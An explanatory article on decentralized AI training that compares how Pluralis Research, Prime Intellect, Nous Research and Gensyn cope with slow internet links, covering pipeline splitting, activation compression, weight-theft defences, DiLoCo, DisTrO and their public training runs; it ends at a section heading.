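# Pluralis Research and its peers in decentralized AI training: Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Gensyn

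## The shared aim, and why slow connections stand in the way

Decentralized training means training one AI model, or a group of linked models, on machines in many places that communicate over ordinary internet links and often belong to different owners. Pluralis Research, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Gensyn have worked on it for years. All four aim to let people without a large data centre take part in making capable models. They hope to pool graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) in universities, small server rooms and private homes.

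At the end of 2025, the largest single data centres held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That was less than 2% of the world's AI chips. Most of the others have owners with other plans for them, and Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to reach only a fraction. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center, a policy research group, found working alternatives to concentrated AI everywhere it looked except in chip manufacturing and training at the scale of the leading models.

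### The four organisations

Ben Fielding and Harry Grieve founded Gensyn, the oldest of the four, in 2020. According to CoinDesk (2025), the idea came from Fielding's time in academia, where computing power was scarce and he expected the same shortage to reach everyone once AI went mainstream. Gensyn's *Litepaper* (2022) proposed a market through which any device in the world could sell computing time for machine learning. The company has since stopped maintaining its early training tools and lists no official training networks as running.

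Nous Research began in 2022 as a loose group of people who had met on Discord and Twitter. Karan Malhotra, Shivani Mitra, Jeffrey Quesnelle and a developer known as Teknium formally founded it in 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Nous Research*. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* argues that when only large corporations can afford to train models, the models will follow a closed company's idea of good behaviour, while a great deal of hardware around the world sits idle. Nous Research still says its purpose is to put powerful AI "in the hands of the many".

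Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann started Prime Intellect in 2023, according to Menlo Ventures, one of its investors. At its public launch in April 2024, Prime Intellect (2024) invited anyone to contribute computing power, money or code to open models and share in owning them. Rowe (2024), reporting the launch for Fortune, described a bet on combining the strength of private industry with the ideals of academic research. Fielding of Gensyn and Mitra of Nous Research were among its first angel investors.

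Alexander Long founded Pluralis Research in December 2023. He started from the view, set out in *A Third Path* (Long, 2025), that open-source AI does not really exist, because outsiders can download Meta's LLaMA models but cannot help make the next one. He also thinks that volunteers alone will never supply enough computing power, so contributors must be able to earn something. His answer is Protocol Learning, which means training and serving a model in pieces that no participant can ever collect into a whole. Pluralis Research wants the resulting models to belong to the collective that trained them.

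### What happens in one training step

Volunteers have pooled computers for science before. SETI@home, launched in 1999, sent recordings from a radio telescope to more than five million participants. Folding@home reached 2.4 exaFLOPS (2.4 billion billion operations a second) during the COVID pandemic, more than any supercomputer of the time. In SETI@home, each volunteer's computer worked on a separate batch of data and didn't need to communicate with the others. Training a model is harder to divide, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

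A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model. Each training step uses a batch of text to adjust the weights slightly. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a model called Pluralis-8B, reports a batch of 2,048 passages of 4,096 tokens each, or about 8.4 million tokens per step.

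In the forward pass, the text enters the first layer as a table of numbers, with one row for each token. Each layer transforms the table and passes the resulting values, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer turns them into a prediction of every next token, and comparing these predictions with the real text gives the loss, a single number that measures the error. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss.

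The update comes last. In its simplest form, it subtracts η times the gradient from each weight, where η is a small number called the learning rate. The common AdamW method also keeps two running averages for each weight, to smooth out the jumps from one batch to the next. Pluralis-8B went through this cycle about 60,000 times. The machines can't run those cycles at the same time, because the gradient in each one depends on the weights that the previous one produced.

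### Whole copies: the cost of exchanging gradients

Data parallelism is the simpler way to divide a training step. Each site holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the replicas identical.

The gradient contains one number for every weight. For a model of 10 billion weights, at 32 bits each, that comes to 320 gigabits. A home connection of 200 megabits per second takes about 27 minutes to move that much data one way.

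A full exchange takes about twice as long. In the usual method, the ring all-reduce, each of N machines cuts its gradient into N slices. The machines pass partial sums round the ring until each has the total for one slice, then pass those totals round until every machine has all of them. Each machine sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradient, or nearly twice its size when N is large. The exchange therefore takes about 53 minutes at every step, which adds up to six years over 60,000 steps.

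Gensyn's *GPT@home* gives a much smaller example. Sending 1 billion 16-bit weights over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes at least 16 seconds. With ten times as many weights, twice as many bits per weight and a fifth of the speed, it would take 100 times as long, which is the same 1,600 seconds.

Pluralis set 200 megabits per second as the minimum download speed for joining its run, but homes usually upload far more slowly, at around 60 megabits per second by Epoch AI's estimate. At that speed the full exchange takes about three hours. Epoch AI also did the calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, and got eight days per step and roughly 5,000 years for the whole training run.

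Inside a data centre, the links between servers carry tens of gigabytes per second, so the same 320 gigabits (40 gigabytes) cross in seconds. The software can also do much of the transfer while the computing continues.

Keeping a whole copy of the model at each site also takes a lot of memory. At 32 bits per number, the 10-billion-parameter model's weights take up 40 gigabytes, the gradient another 40 and AdamW's two averages 80, before activations. A good gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. A site can split its copy across several GPUs with fast links between them, but together they still have to hold the whole model. As Gensyn points out, the site with the least memory then limits the size of the model for everyone.

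### A split model: the cost of passing activations

Pipeline parallelism instead divides the model into stages, each a group of consecutive layers held by a different machine. Each machine needs only enough memory for its own stage, so a large model can run on small GPUs.

In the forward pass, each stage sends its activations to the next. In the backward pass, each stage sends back the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations it received, a table of the same size. The gradients of the weights stay on the machine that holds those weights. To keep all the stages busy, the system splits the batch into small pieces, or microbatches, so that different stages can work on different pieces at the same time.

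In Pluralis-8B, each token has 5,120 values at a stage boundary. A passage of 4,096 tokens therefore produces 4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits, or about 671 megabits, which take 3.4 seconds to cross a 200-megabit link. The backward pass takes another 3.4 seconds. These transfers are much shorter than 53 minutes, but they recur for every microbatch. In the actual run, Pluralis compressed this traffic about a hundredfold, and a contributor's machine took a median of 0.28 seconds to compute one microbatch. Without compression, each transfer would have taken twelve times as long as the computation, leaving the GPU idle most of the time.

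Over a whole step, communication takes longer in total than with data parallelism. If one machine served a stage alone, 2,048 passages at 6.7 seconds each would keep its link busy for 3.8 hours. Sharing the stage among fifteen machines would cut that to about 15 minutes. The real run, which used compression, took about 50 seconds per step.

When machines share a stage, the first problem returns on a smaller scale, because they hold copies of the same layers and must keep them in sync. A single layer of Pluralis-8B, counted at full size, has around 310 million weights, or 10 gigabits, which takes most of a minute to send over the same link.

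The two kinds of traffic also grow differently. The gradient is the same size whether a machine has worked through ten passages or ten thousand, so replicas can reduce traffic by exchanging less often, if the model still learns well that way. Activations can't be delayed, because the next stage has nothing to do until they arrive. But pipelines get easier to run as models get wider. Doubling the number of values per token doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing, so each machine has more work to do while data is in transit.

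Data centres also use tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside each layer. It requires an exchange at every layer, and Pluralis left it out as unworkable over the internet, partly because of delay. A round trip between two homes takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, compared with a few microseconds in a data centre, and compression doesn't shorten that delay.

### Unequal machines and sudden departures

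Even if the connections were fast enough, the machines would still differ. Pluralis screened everyone who joined its run, yet the machines' download speeds ranged from 213 megabits to 7.7 gigabits per second, and their main memory from 80 gigabytes to 2 terabytes. Ordinary training software gives each machine an equal share of the work and waits for all of them at every step, so the whole group runs at the speed of its slowest card, and a card too small for its share can't take part.

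Contributors also leave. In the five weeks that the Pluralis-8B run was open to the public, with about 60 outside machines connected at a time, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues describe a setting where machines leave every few minutes, but their own counts work out to about one departure every 80 minutes and an average stay of a little over three days. Data centres are still far more stable. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every six years of a single GPU's running time.

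Standard software can cope with the kind of failure Meta had, but not with the other kind. Programs such as Megatron-LM exchange data through a communication library, such as Nvidia's NCCL, which numbers every machine at the start and then fixes the list. An all-reduce needs data from every machine on that list. If one disappears partway through, the rest wait until a time limit runs out, then the library shuts down the group and the job ends. Because machines can't leave or join the list, the operator has to restart the whole job from the last saved copy of the model.

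Losing a machine is a nuisance in a data centre. A spare takes over its number and loads the saved copy over a fast network, and the run continues. Over a home link, a newcomer to the 10-billion model would need 80 minutes to download the weights and both of AdamW's averages, 960 gigabits in total. At the rate of departures that Pluralis saw, another participant would leave at about the time the newcomer was ready.

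Strangers may also cheat, as some did on SETI@home even though there was no money to be made. Epoch AI regards trust, unequal machines and participants leaving as hard but manageable engineering problems, and low bandwidth as the more important problem. The four organisations took different approaches to low bandwidth.

Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Gensyn have mostly kept a whole model at every site and reduced the data the sites send each other. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, copies of the model train alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges. DisTrO, from Nous Research, heavily compresses the updates that copies send each other. Pluralis instead split the model across sites and worked on compressing the activations sent between them. Long recalls that in 2023 all but one of the researchers he spoke to disagreed with him, and that a senior figure at a leading lab told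 a friend the idea "would break 'training physics'". But a 2023 method called SWARM had already split a model of more than a billion weights into stages and trained it over slow links, and Pluralis's system builds on that method.

The choice also determines who ends up with the model. Every site that trains a whole copy can keep it, which suits an organisation that plans to publish the weights anyway. But Long's plan for paying contributors works only if nobody can take a full set of the weights.

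## Pluralis Research: splitting one model among the participants

Long's plan for paying contributors is based on an argument about who can afford to train large models. Meta and a few other companies give away some of the models they train, and outsiders depend on their goodwill. Long doesn't expect cheaper AI to change that. Falling prices didn't stop Standard Oil from gaining a monopoly in the thirty years after it started, when kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5.

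Training a rival to the leading models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than Long expects from volunteers. People who lend a GPU for months pay for the electricity and give up what the card could otherwise earn, and the money to repay them has to come from the finished model's users. But weights are easy to copy. A participant with a full set could run the model privately, or sell access for less than the group charges because they wouldn't have to recover the cost of training. The people who paid for the training would then get little or nothing back.

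Economists call a good excludable when its seller can refuse it to those who don't pay. Long wants to make a model excludable by withholding only the complete weights, while its code, data and design stay public. Users would pay the network to answer their questions, and the network would share the income among the contributors. Someone with a good idea and no capital could then recruit computing power by offering part-ownership of the model. If this worked, Long expects the market would eventually fund a bigger training run than any at the leading labs. In March 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI* (Weiss, 2025) reported the company's first large funding round.

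Being able to charge for the model doesn't guarantee customers, since it would still have to be better or cheaper than the free ones. The split also has to prevent a determined participant from collecting every part.

### Making copied parts useless

Dividing the model isn't enough to stop such a participant. An attacker could serve one stage, copy its weights, leave, and come back under another name to serve the next. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of collecting all S stages as roughly (pRT)^S, where p is the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of replicas of each stage and T the number of time steps. The approximation holds only while pRT is small. Over the millions of steps in training and use, the attacker becomes almost certain to succeed.

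Their defence is to keep changing the weights in ways that cancel out. For example, a model might multiply its input by 2 in one stage and by 3 in the next, giving 6 times the input. Multiplying the first weight by 5 and dividing the second by 5 changes them to 10 and 0.6, whose product is still 6. Doing the same with a factor of 4 changes them to 40 and 0.15. An attacker who copied the first weight before this second change and the second weight after it would have 10 and 0.15, which together multiply the input by 1.5 instead of 6.

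Real stages hold matrices, but the method is the same. Let A be the last weight matrix before a boundary and B the first one after it. One of the two machines generates a random invertible matrix T and sends it to the other. The machine holding A replaces it with AT, the machine holding B replaces it with T⁻¹B, and both delete T. Since T and T⁻¹ cancel, the model gives the same answers. Long and colleagues prefer random rotations for T, because rotations don't stretch vectors and so add very little rounding error.

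Machines have access to the latest transform, so an attacker can still match parts taken one period apart. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer's input is also added to its output, which ties every stage to the transforms at both its ends. According to the paper, an attacker therefore needs all the stages within three consecutive periods, and the chance of getting them falls to about (T−2)(3pR)^S.

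In that formula, the chance of a theft depends heavily on the number of stages. If 3pR is 0.2, about the highest value the paper treats as safe, and the transform changes every 30 seconds, a year contains about a million periods. Over that year, the chance of a theft is below one in 50 million with 20 stages, but a theft is almost certain with seven, the number in Pluralis-8B. The formula assumes that machines get a new random stage in every period. The paper recommends keeping each machine in one stage, which would lower the odds of a theft.

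In tests, 10,000 transforms left the predictions of two small models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, practically unchanged at 32-bit precision. Long and colleagues also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, with and without rotations. The final losses differed by at most 0.01, and the transforms added 1.6% to the training time.

They then simulated an attack by joining mismatched parts of a 1-billion-weight Llama model and training the result until it worked again. This took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch. That is a strong result, but the test model had a boundary at every layer. Pluralis-8B has only six boundaries across its 32 layers, which would leave an attacker fewer joins to repair.

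All these tests ran on single machines. The training tests used an optimizer called Muon, whose updates rotate along with the weights. Pluralis-8B was trained with AdamW, which also averages the square of each weight's gradient, and those squares don't rotate in the same way. The published settings for the Pluralis-8B run list no transforms, so the defence has not yet been tested with real participants.

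Long's essay promises better auditing than shared weights allow, but the later paper warns that nobody could inspect the weights for safety or switch the model off, which might help people who want to host harmful services. It suggests having a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use.

### Sending 51 numbers instead of 5,120

Splitting one model among participants is practical only if activations can cross home connections fast enough. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes Pluralis's solution, the subspace network, which is designed for links as slow as 80 megabits per second.

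The method relies on the way a transformer builds up its activations. Each token starts as a row of d numbers (5,120 in Pluralis-8B), and each layer adds its result to that row rather than replacing it. The additions come from two weight matrices per layer, called output projections, so controlling those matrices is enough to control everything the layers can add.

Pluralis requires every output projection W to have the form

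W = ZUᵀ

where U is a fixed table with d rows and k columns, shared by all the stages, and k is about 51. The model learns Z, which has only k columns. A layer therefore calculates k numbers for each token, and Uᵀ spreads them over all 5,120 positions. In geometric terms, all the additions lie in the same 51-dimensional subspace.

The starting row has a fixed part for each token, which every machine can look up, and a learned part, which must also lie in the subspace. To send a row, a machine subtracts the fixed part and multiplies the rest by U, which leaves k coordinates. The receiver multiplies them by Uᵀ and adds the fixed part back. This recovers the original row exactly, apart from rounding, because everything left after the subtraction lies in the subspace. The gradients sent back between stages shrink in the same way.

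For a passage of 4,096 tokens, the transfer shrinks from 671 megabits to 4,096 × 51 × 32 bits, or about 6.7 megabits. On a 200-megabit link, it takes 0.03 seconds instead of 3.4, and a contributor's machine can do it while computing. In the Pluralis-8B run, Avraham and colleagues measured a median wait for data of 0.14 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds of computing. Bandwidth above the minimum didn't affect how much work a machine did. Machines with longer network delays did less work, although they also tended to have different GPUs.

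The transfer loses no information, but the model's layers can write in only 51 of 5,120 directions. Factoring the matrices also leaves Pluralis-8B with 8.6 billion trainable weights, compared with about 12 billion in an unrestricted model of the same shape. Ramasinghe and colleagues report that their restricted models learned as well as models trained in a data centre. In a later test of a model with 1 billion weights, Avraham and colleagues found that the loss matched that of a centralized run for 10,000 steps, but they don't state whether the centralized model was also restricted.

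This constraint may do little harm, since Pluralis found in follow-up work that models trained with the Muon optimizer develop similarly compressible weights without it. The company has since published a different method for existing open-weight models, which can't be given this structure after training. The method compresses most passes through the model and uses occasional uncompressed passes to correct the gradients.

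### Keeping the replicas of a stage together

Several machines hold copies of each stage, and those copies have to stay similar. In Node0, its first large public run, Pluralis used PowerSGD to compress the gradients these machines exchanged. PowerSGD replaces each table of gradients with the product of two much thinner tables. Each machine stores what the compression leaves out and adds it to its next gradient. The compression made the exchanges small, but the machines still had to finish one at every step, because a gradient is only useful for the step that produced it.

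Weights change slowly, so slightly old ones are still worth averaging. Beton and colleagues relied on this in SPARTA (sparse parameter averaging, 2025), in which replicas train separately and average a small part of their weights at a time. In Pluralis-8B, the replicas of a stage averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, rotating through 20 slices so that each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. For a single layer, each round moved about 0.5 gigabits instead of 10.

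Pluralis calls its version AsyncSPARTA because the averaging happens in the background while training continues. By the time an average arrives, the machine's weights have changed, and overwriting them would discard its latest updates. Each machine instead adds the difference between the average and the weight's value when the round began. If a weight started at 1.00, the average is 1.04, and training has since changed the local copy to 1.03, the machine adds 0.04 to get 1.07.

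Because the replicas are no longer identical, a passage has to return through the same machines on the backward pass. When Avraham and colleagues trained a 1-billion-weight model and let passages return through any available replica, the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps. Learning also slowed when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging rounds. A machine that fails two rounds out of three now removes itself.

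Newcomers arrive with old weights, so they spend 400 steps receiving averages without contributing to them. For another 100 steps they process text to bring their optimizer up to date, but their results are still left out of the averages. The two phases together take about seven hours at the run's speed.

### What the public runs achieved

Node0-7.5B ran in September 2025. The run involved more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world, but the model was trained on only 36.6 billion tokens, according to *What is Agora?*, Pluralis' list of its runs. That is about five tokens per weight.

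Pluralis-8B was trained from 14 May to 23 June 2026 on a new system called Agora, using 500 billion tokens (531.8 billion according to the company's list) of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. Pluralis ran the first 5,000 steps on its own machines, then opened the run to the public. In all, 176 operators contributed 330 machines, with about 60 connected at a time.

Anyone could apply, but each machine needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory, a 200-megabit download speed and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis' *Requirements* page warns that the delay is measured to machines in North America, and that applicants' machines on other continents almost always fail this requirement. The page also limits each account to two machines. Demand was well above capacity, and of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got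 in, usually after a few hours of trying.

Pluralis excluded most data-centre GPUs to make the test harder, but it allowed one, the L40S, which was the most common card by the end. Many of the contributors' machines were probably servers. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a home computer, and the company's instructions explain how to rent a GPU from a cloud provider.

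Agora processed about 170,000 tokens a second. To compare its efficiency with a data centre's, Avraham and colleagues divided that speed by the GPUs' combined peak computing power. The result was 63% of what H100s in one cluster achieve when training Llama 3.1 8B, which is impressive for machines that constantly joined and left over ordinary internet connections.

The final training loss was 2.41, equivalent on average to choosing the next token from about 11 equally likely ones. Avraham and colleagues compared the run with a centralized one, which had a slightly lower loss throughout but stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The centralized model used the same subspace compression and the same kind of averaging, so the small gap measures the effect of unequal machines, departures and failed exchanges. The comparison doesn't show how much the compression affects the loss at this model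 size.

Pluralis-8B's training stopped early. Its learning rate was set to fall over 154,900 steps, enough to cover all 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and was still at more than 60% of its peak when training ended. Models usually improve as the rate comes down, so the loss of 2.41 may understate how well the method works. Avraham and colleagues report no benchmark scores, so it is hard to tell how Pluralis-8B compares with other models of its size. They explain that they wanted to match centralized training and weren't trying to build a leading model.

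### How much Pluralis ran itself

Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, which had about 30% of the pooled computing power, and kept four machines in each middle stage. The machines in the first and last stages averaged 504 trillion operations a second, the rating of an RTX PRO 6000. If Pluralis's 20 machines in the middle stages used the same card, it supplied about 56% of the total. Its share was higher at the start, at 92% in an early reading from the run's dashboard.

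The company also ran the trainers, programs that hold no weights but carry each passage from stage to stage. Only its machines calculated the averages, because a contributor who left halfway through would have spoiled the round for everyone. Pluralis's admission service, the Authorizer, checked each applicant's hardware and software, assigned it a stage and issued a signed pass that other machines could verify. The passes expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove a participant by refusing to renew its pass.

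This conflicts with the same report's claim that no single party ever has the full weights. Pluralis had every stage on its own machines and saved copies to its own cloud storage every 500 steps, so it could have put the full model together at any time. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized" and that it needed specific Pluralis machines. They say their goal is a protocol without central control.

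Outsiders could not collect the whole model because Pluralis kept the first and last stages, but that protection depended on trusting the company. The Authorizer rejected altered software, but Avraham and colleagues list protection from hostile peers, who join in order to disrupt training, as "not yet implemented".

### Larger models

Pluralis argues that its approach will work better as models grow, because widening a model increases computation faster than network traffic. Longer computing times would also help hide network delays, and compression may improve. The 1-billion-weight model needed 40 coordinates per token at a width of 2,048, while Pluralis-8B used 51 at a width of 5,120. Avraham and colleagues do not claim that two models establish a law.

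The argument is strongest if each stage gets deeper as the model gets wider. But a stage has to fit on one contributor's GPU, so a larger model will probably need more stages, and every extra boundary between stages adds a delay. Larger stages also take longer to download and average.

Pluralis-13B, the latest run on the company's list, trained on 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026. Pluralis describes it as a test of an upgraded system. The new design has 13 stages instead of seven, most still with four layers, according to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*. Machines now send activations straight to the next stage instead of through a trainer, which removes one of the two trips at each boundary. They also average their weights every five steps. Avraham and colleagues had suggested averaging more often after the replicas in the previous run drifted apart slightly faster than their average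 moved.

Coordination, by contrast, became more centralized. In Pluralis-8B, the participants jointly stored a directory of who was connected and how far each had got. Lookups and updates took about ten times as long when outside machines joined, so Pluralis moved the directory to its own servers. The machines now pass their work directly to each other but need the company's servers to find one another.

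## Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Gensyn: a whole model at every site

A site that holds the whole model can run every layer, so it can train for hundreds of steps without waiting for other sites. If it drops out, the other sites still have all the weights, and the run loses only the work that site had done since the last exchange. In a pipeline, training stops if a stage has no machines left. Each site needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. A site could also keep that copy, but Prime Intellect and Nous Research publish their weights anyway.

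### DiLoCo: averaging once every few hundred steps

Ordinary data parallelism averages gradients at every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let the copies drift apart for a while and then average how far they have moved. Every site begins a round with the same weights, θ. Site i trains alone on its own data for H steps, using AdamW, and ends up with weights θᵢ. The k sites then calculate their average change:

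Δ = (1/k) Σ (θᵢ − θ)

A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies Δ to θ, and every site starts the next round from the result. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites finish with 1.04 and 1.08. The average change is 0.06, so plain averaging would set the weight to 1.06. DiLoCo's outer optimizer, Nesterov momentum, also adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that keeps rising gets an additional increase. Plain averaging did poorly in Google DeepMind's tests.

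With eight sites and H = 500, a model with 150 million weights reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. Conventional training on the same amount of data, with an exchange at every step, reached 15.30. Both runs began from a model already trained conventionally for 24,000 steps, though starting from scratch made little difference. Averaging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised the perplexity by only 2.9%.

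Extra sites were less useful. Going from 8 sites to 64 took eight times the computing but only lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to pool thousands of small sites. Douillard and colleagues tested models of up to 400 million weights, so they also left open whether the method would work at a useful size.

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect released OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of DiLoCo, in 2024 and then used DiLoCo to train a much larger model. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes this model, which has 10 billion weights and which Prime Intellect and its partners trained on 1 trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024.

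The sites exchanged their changes every 100 steps, which cut the traffic a hundredfold. They also sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, which brought the total reduction to a factor of 400. For a model of this size on a 200-megabit home link, communication would take about 13 minutes every 100 steps, or an average of 8 seconds per step, instead of 53 minutes at every step.

The software fits each number into 8 bits by rounding it to one of 256 levels, spread across six standard deviations on either side of the mean. The machines convert the numbers back to 32 bits before adding them, so rounding errors don't build up as the sums pass round the ring. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that rounding the changes to the weights does less damage than rounding the weights themselves.

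The run used up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s, in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia. Their links carried between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second. A round of 100 steps took 38 minutes, and the time for the exchange that followed depended on distance:

| Location of the servers | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
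| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| Three continents | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

These are good results for links about a thousand times slower than those in a data centre. But elsewhere the same report puts communication at 2 to 10% of training time, although its own timings imply 4 to 17%.

The software removed any server that had sent no signal for six seconds, and if one failed during an exchange, the rest tried again without it. The run could not recover this way when it lost 4 of 12 servers at once, so the team went back to a saved copy. When a new server joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model, which was tolerable because one joined only every few days.

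Thirty companies and individuals supplied the machines, including Hugging Face, Arcee AI and some people known only by their online names. Prime Intellect had invited anyone to contribute computing power, but contributors to this run needed an H100 server, so someone with only a gaming card couldn't take part. All the servers were on a private network.

INTELLECT-1 was roughly as good as Meta's LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from the previous year, 2023, trained on the same amount of data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%, LLaMA-7B scored 35.1% and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% and LLaMA-7B scored 78.2%. Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 only with other groups' models, so it is unclear how much, if at all, DiLoCo lowered its scores. Post-training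 raised its MMLU score to 49.9%, with help from the outputs of Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model that Meta had trained centrally.

An exchange among all the sites is only as fast as the slowest link, and the problem gets worse as more sites join. Gensyn instead averages copies of the model in random pairs. In *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025), each copy trains for 50 steps, combines its changes with those of one randomly chosen partner, and moves its weights a little closer to the partner's. Because partners change each round, all the copies stay roughly similar. With 32 GPUs on simulated links of 100 megabits per second, a step took an average of 15 seconds, compared with 62 seconds for DiLoCo and almost 90 minutes for standard training.

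Gensyn tested NoLoCo in its own experiments rather than in a public run, on models with up to 6.8 billion weights. NoLoCo's final perplexity was usually slightly better than DiLoCo's. Both were worse than standard training, typically by a few percent but by about 30% or more for a small model with 16 copies. NoLoCo can also divide each copy into pipeline stages and send the activations along a different random route at each step, which makes it similar to Pluralis's approach.

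### DeMo and DisTrO: sending only the largest changes

Nous Research kept the exchange at every step but made it very small. Its method, DisTrO, grew out of the optimizer *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024). DeMo works on momentum, the running total of recent gradients that most optimizers keep. Normally all copies of the model have the same momentum, but in DeMo each machine builds up its own from its own data.

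At each step, a machine cuts its momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress photographs. The transform rewrites the 4,096 numbers in a block as a mixture of 4,096 wave patterns, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. Most of the information tends to be in a few strong patterns, so the machine sends only the k largest coefficients and their positions. In the tests, k ranged from 1 to 32. Every machine combines the coefficients from all the others, reverses the transform and applies the same update.

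The machine then subtracts what it sent from its own momentum and keeps the rest. Suppose two patterns have strengths of 10 and 3, and the machine can send only one. It sends the 10 and keeps the 3. If the next gradient adds 1 to the first pattern and 3 to the second, their strengths become 1 and 6, so the machine sends the second. Without the subtraction, it would keep sending the same strong patterns and the model would learn badly. Peng and colleagues found that subtracting only a fifth of what was sent worked even better.

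They trained two models on 100 billion tokens each, using 64 H100s. For the model with about 300 million weights, each GPU sent 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637, an 85-fold reduction, with no loss of accuracy. For the model with about 1 billion weights, each GPU sent 55 megabytes per step instead of 2,417, and the model scored slightly higher on all three benchmarks than one trained with AdamW.

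Nous Research reported a larger reduction in an earlier DisTrO test, in which it trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on 105 billion tokens using 32 H100s. The data each GPU received per step fell 857-fold, from 74.4 gigabytes to 86.8 megabytes. The final loss was a little lower than with AdamW (2.373 against 2.449), but training took 19.8 hours instead of 17.1.

The starting figure of 74.4 gigabytes looks too high. A 16-bit gradient for this model takes up 2.4 gigabytes, and 31 times 2.4 is 74.4, so the figure seems to be based on every GPU receiving a full gradient from each of the other 31. With the ring all-reduce that data centres normally use, each GPU would receive about 4.7 gigabytes, and the saving would still be about 54-fold. The saving shrinks as more machines join, because each one has to download the coefficients from all the others, whereas the traffic per machine in a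 ring hardly changes.

According to VentureBeat's *This could change everything*, the developers didn't know whether the saving would grow or shrink with larger models. Nous Research has since tried the method on much larger ones.

### Psyche: from a 15B test to Hermes 4.3

Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* describes the first public DisTrO run, in 2024, which trained a model with 15 billion weights for more than 11,000 steps. Oracle, Lambda Labs, Crusoe, Northern Data and the Andromeda Cluster supplied the computing power. The run could add machines partway through and survived the failure of individual ones, but all the machines came from established cloud and data-centre providers.

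Nous Research built the Psyche network to open such runs to more people. Its coordinator is a program on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers. The program keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next and supplies the random numbers that determine who trains on which data. Machines send training updates directly to each other rather than through the blockchain.

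A run is divided into blocks of, for example, 500 steps. Newcomers download the model between blocks, and owners can also leave then if they find better-paid work for their GPUs. If a machine drops out during a block, the others report it, and the coordinator removes it and has its data processed again.

Nous Research also changed DisTrO. Machines now send only the sign of each coefficient, plus or minus, which makes the updates more than three times smaller. They start the next step while the updates from the last one are still arriving, and apply each update two steps late.

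Nous Research planned to demonstrate this by training Consilience 40B, a model with 40 billion weights, on 20 trillion tokens. That would take about 80 times as much computing as INTELLECT-1. The company screened the suppliers of computing power in advance, but said it would open the network over time.

The run ended early. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called it the largest distributed pretraining run to date and said it had proved that training at this size works over the internet. The company now wanted to make better models, starting with small experiments to find the best mix of data. The announcement doesn't give the number of tokens reached. The PsycheFoundation page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists the last 40B checkpoint in August 2025, followed by a series of test models with 4 billion weights. Consilience therefore showed that Psyche could train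 a model of this size, but not that it could complete a full pretraining run with a competitive result.

The next large model, Hermes 4.3, needed only post-training, which takes much less computing than pretraining. It starts from Seed-OSS-36B, a finished base model from ByteDance. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes two training runs, one centralized with AdamW and one on Psyche with DisTrO. The Psyche run used 24 nodes in data centres, whose owners Nous Research doesn't name, and processed 144,000 tokens a second. All the communication took place while the machines were computing.

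Nous Research released both versions, and the Psyche version did better on a set of benchmarks. This is the closest any of these groups has come to a fair test on a model people use. However, the two runs used different optimizers, so the result shows that Psyche can match central training but not why it did better. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has since been raising money to sell an AI agent.

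### Reinforcement learning: most machines only write answers

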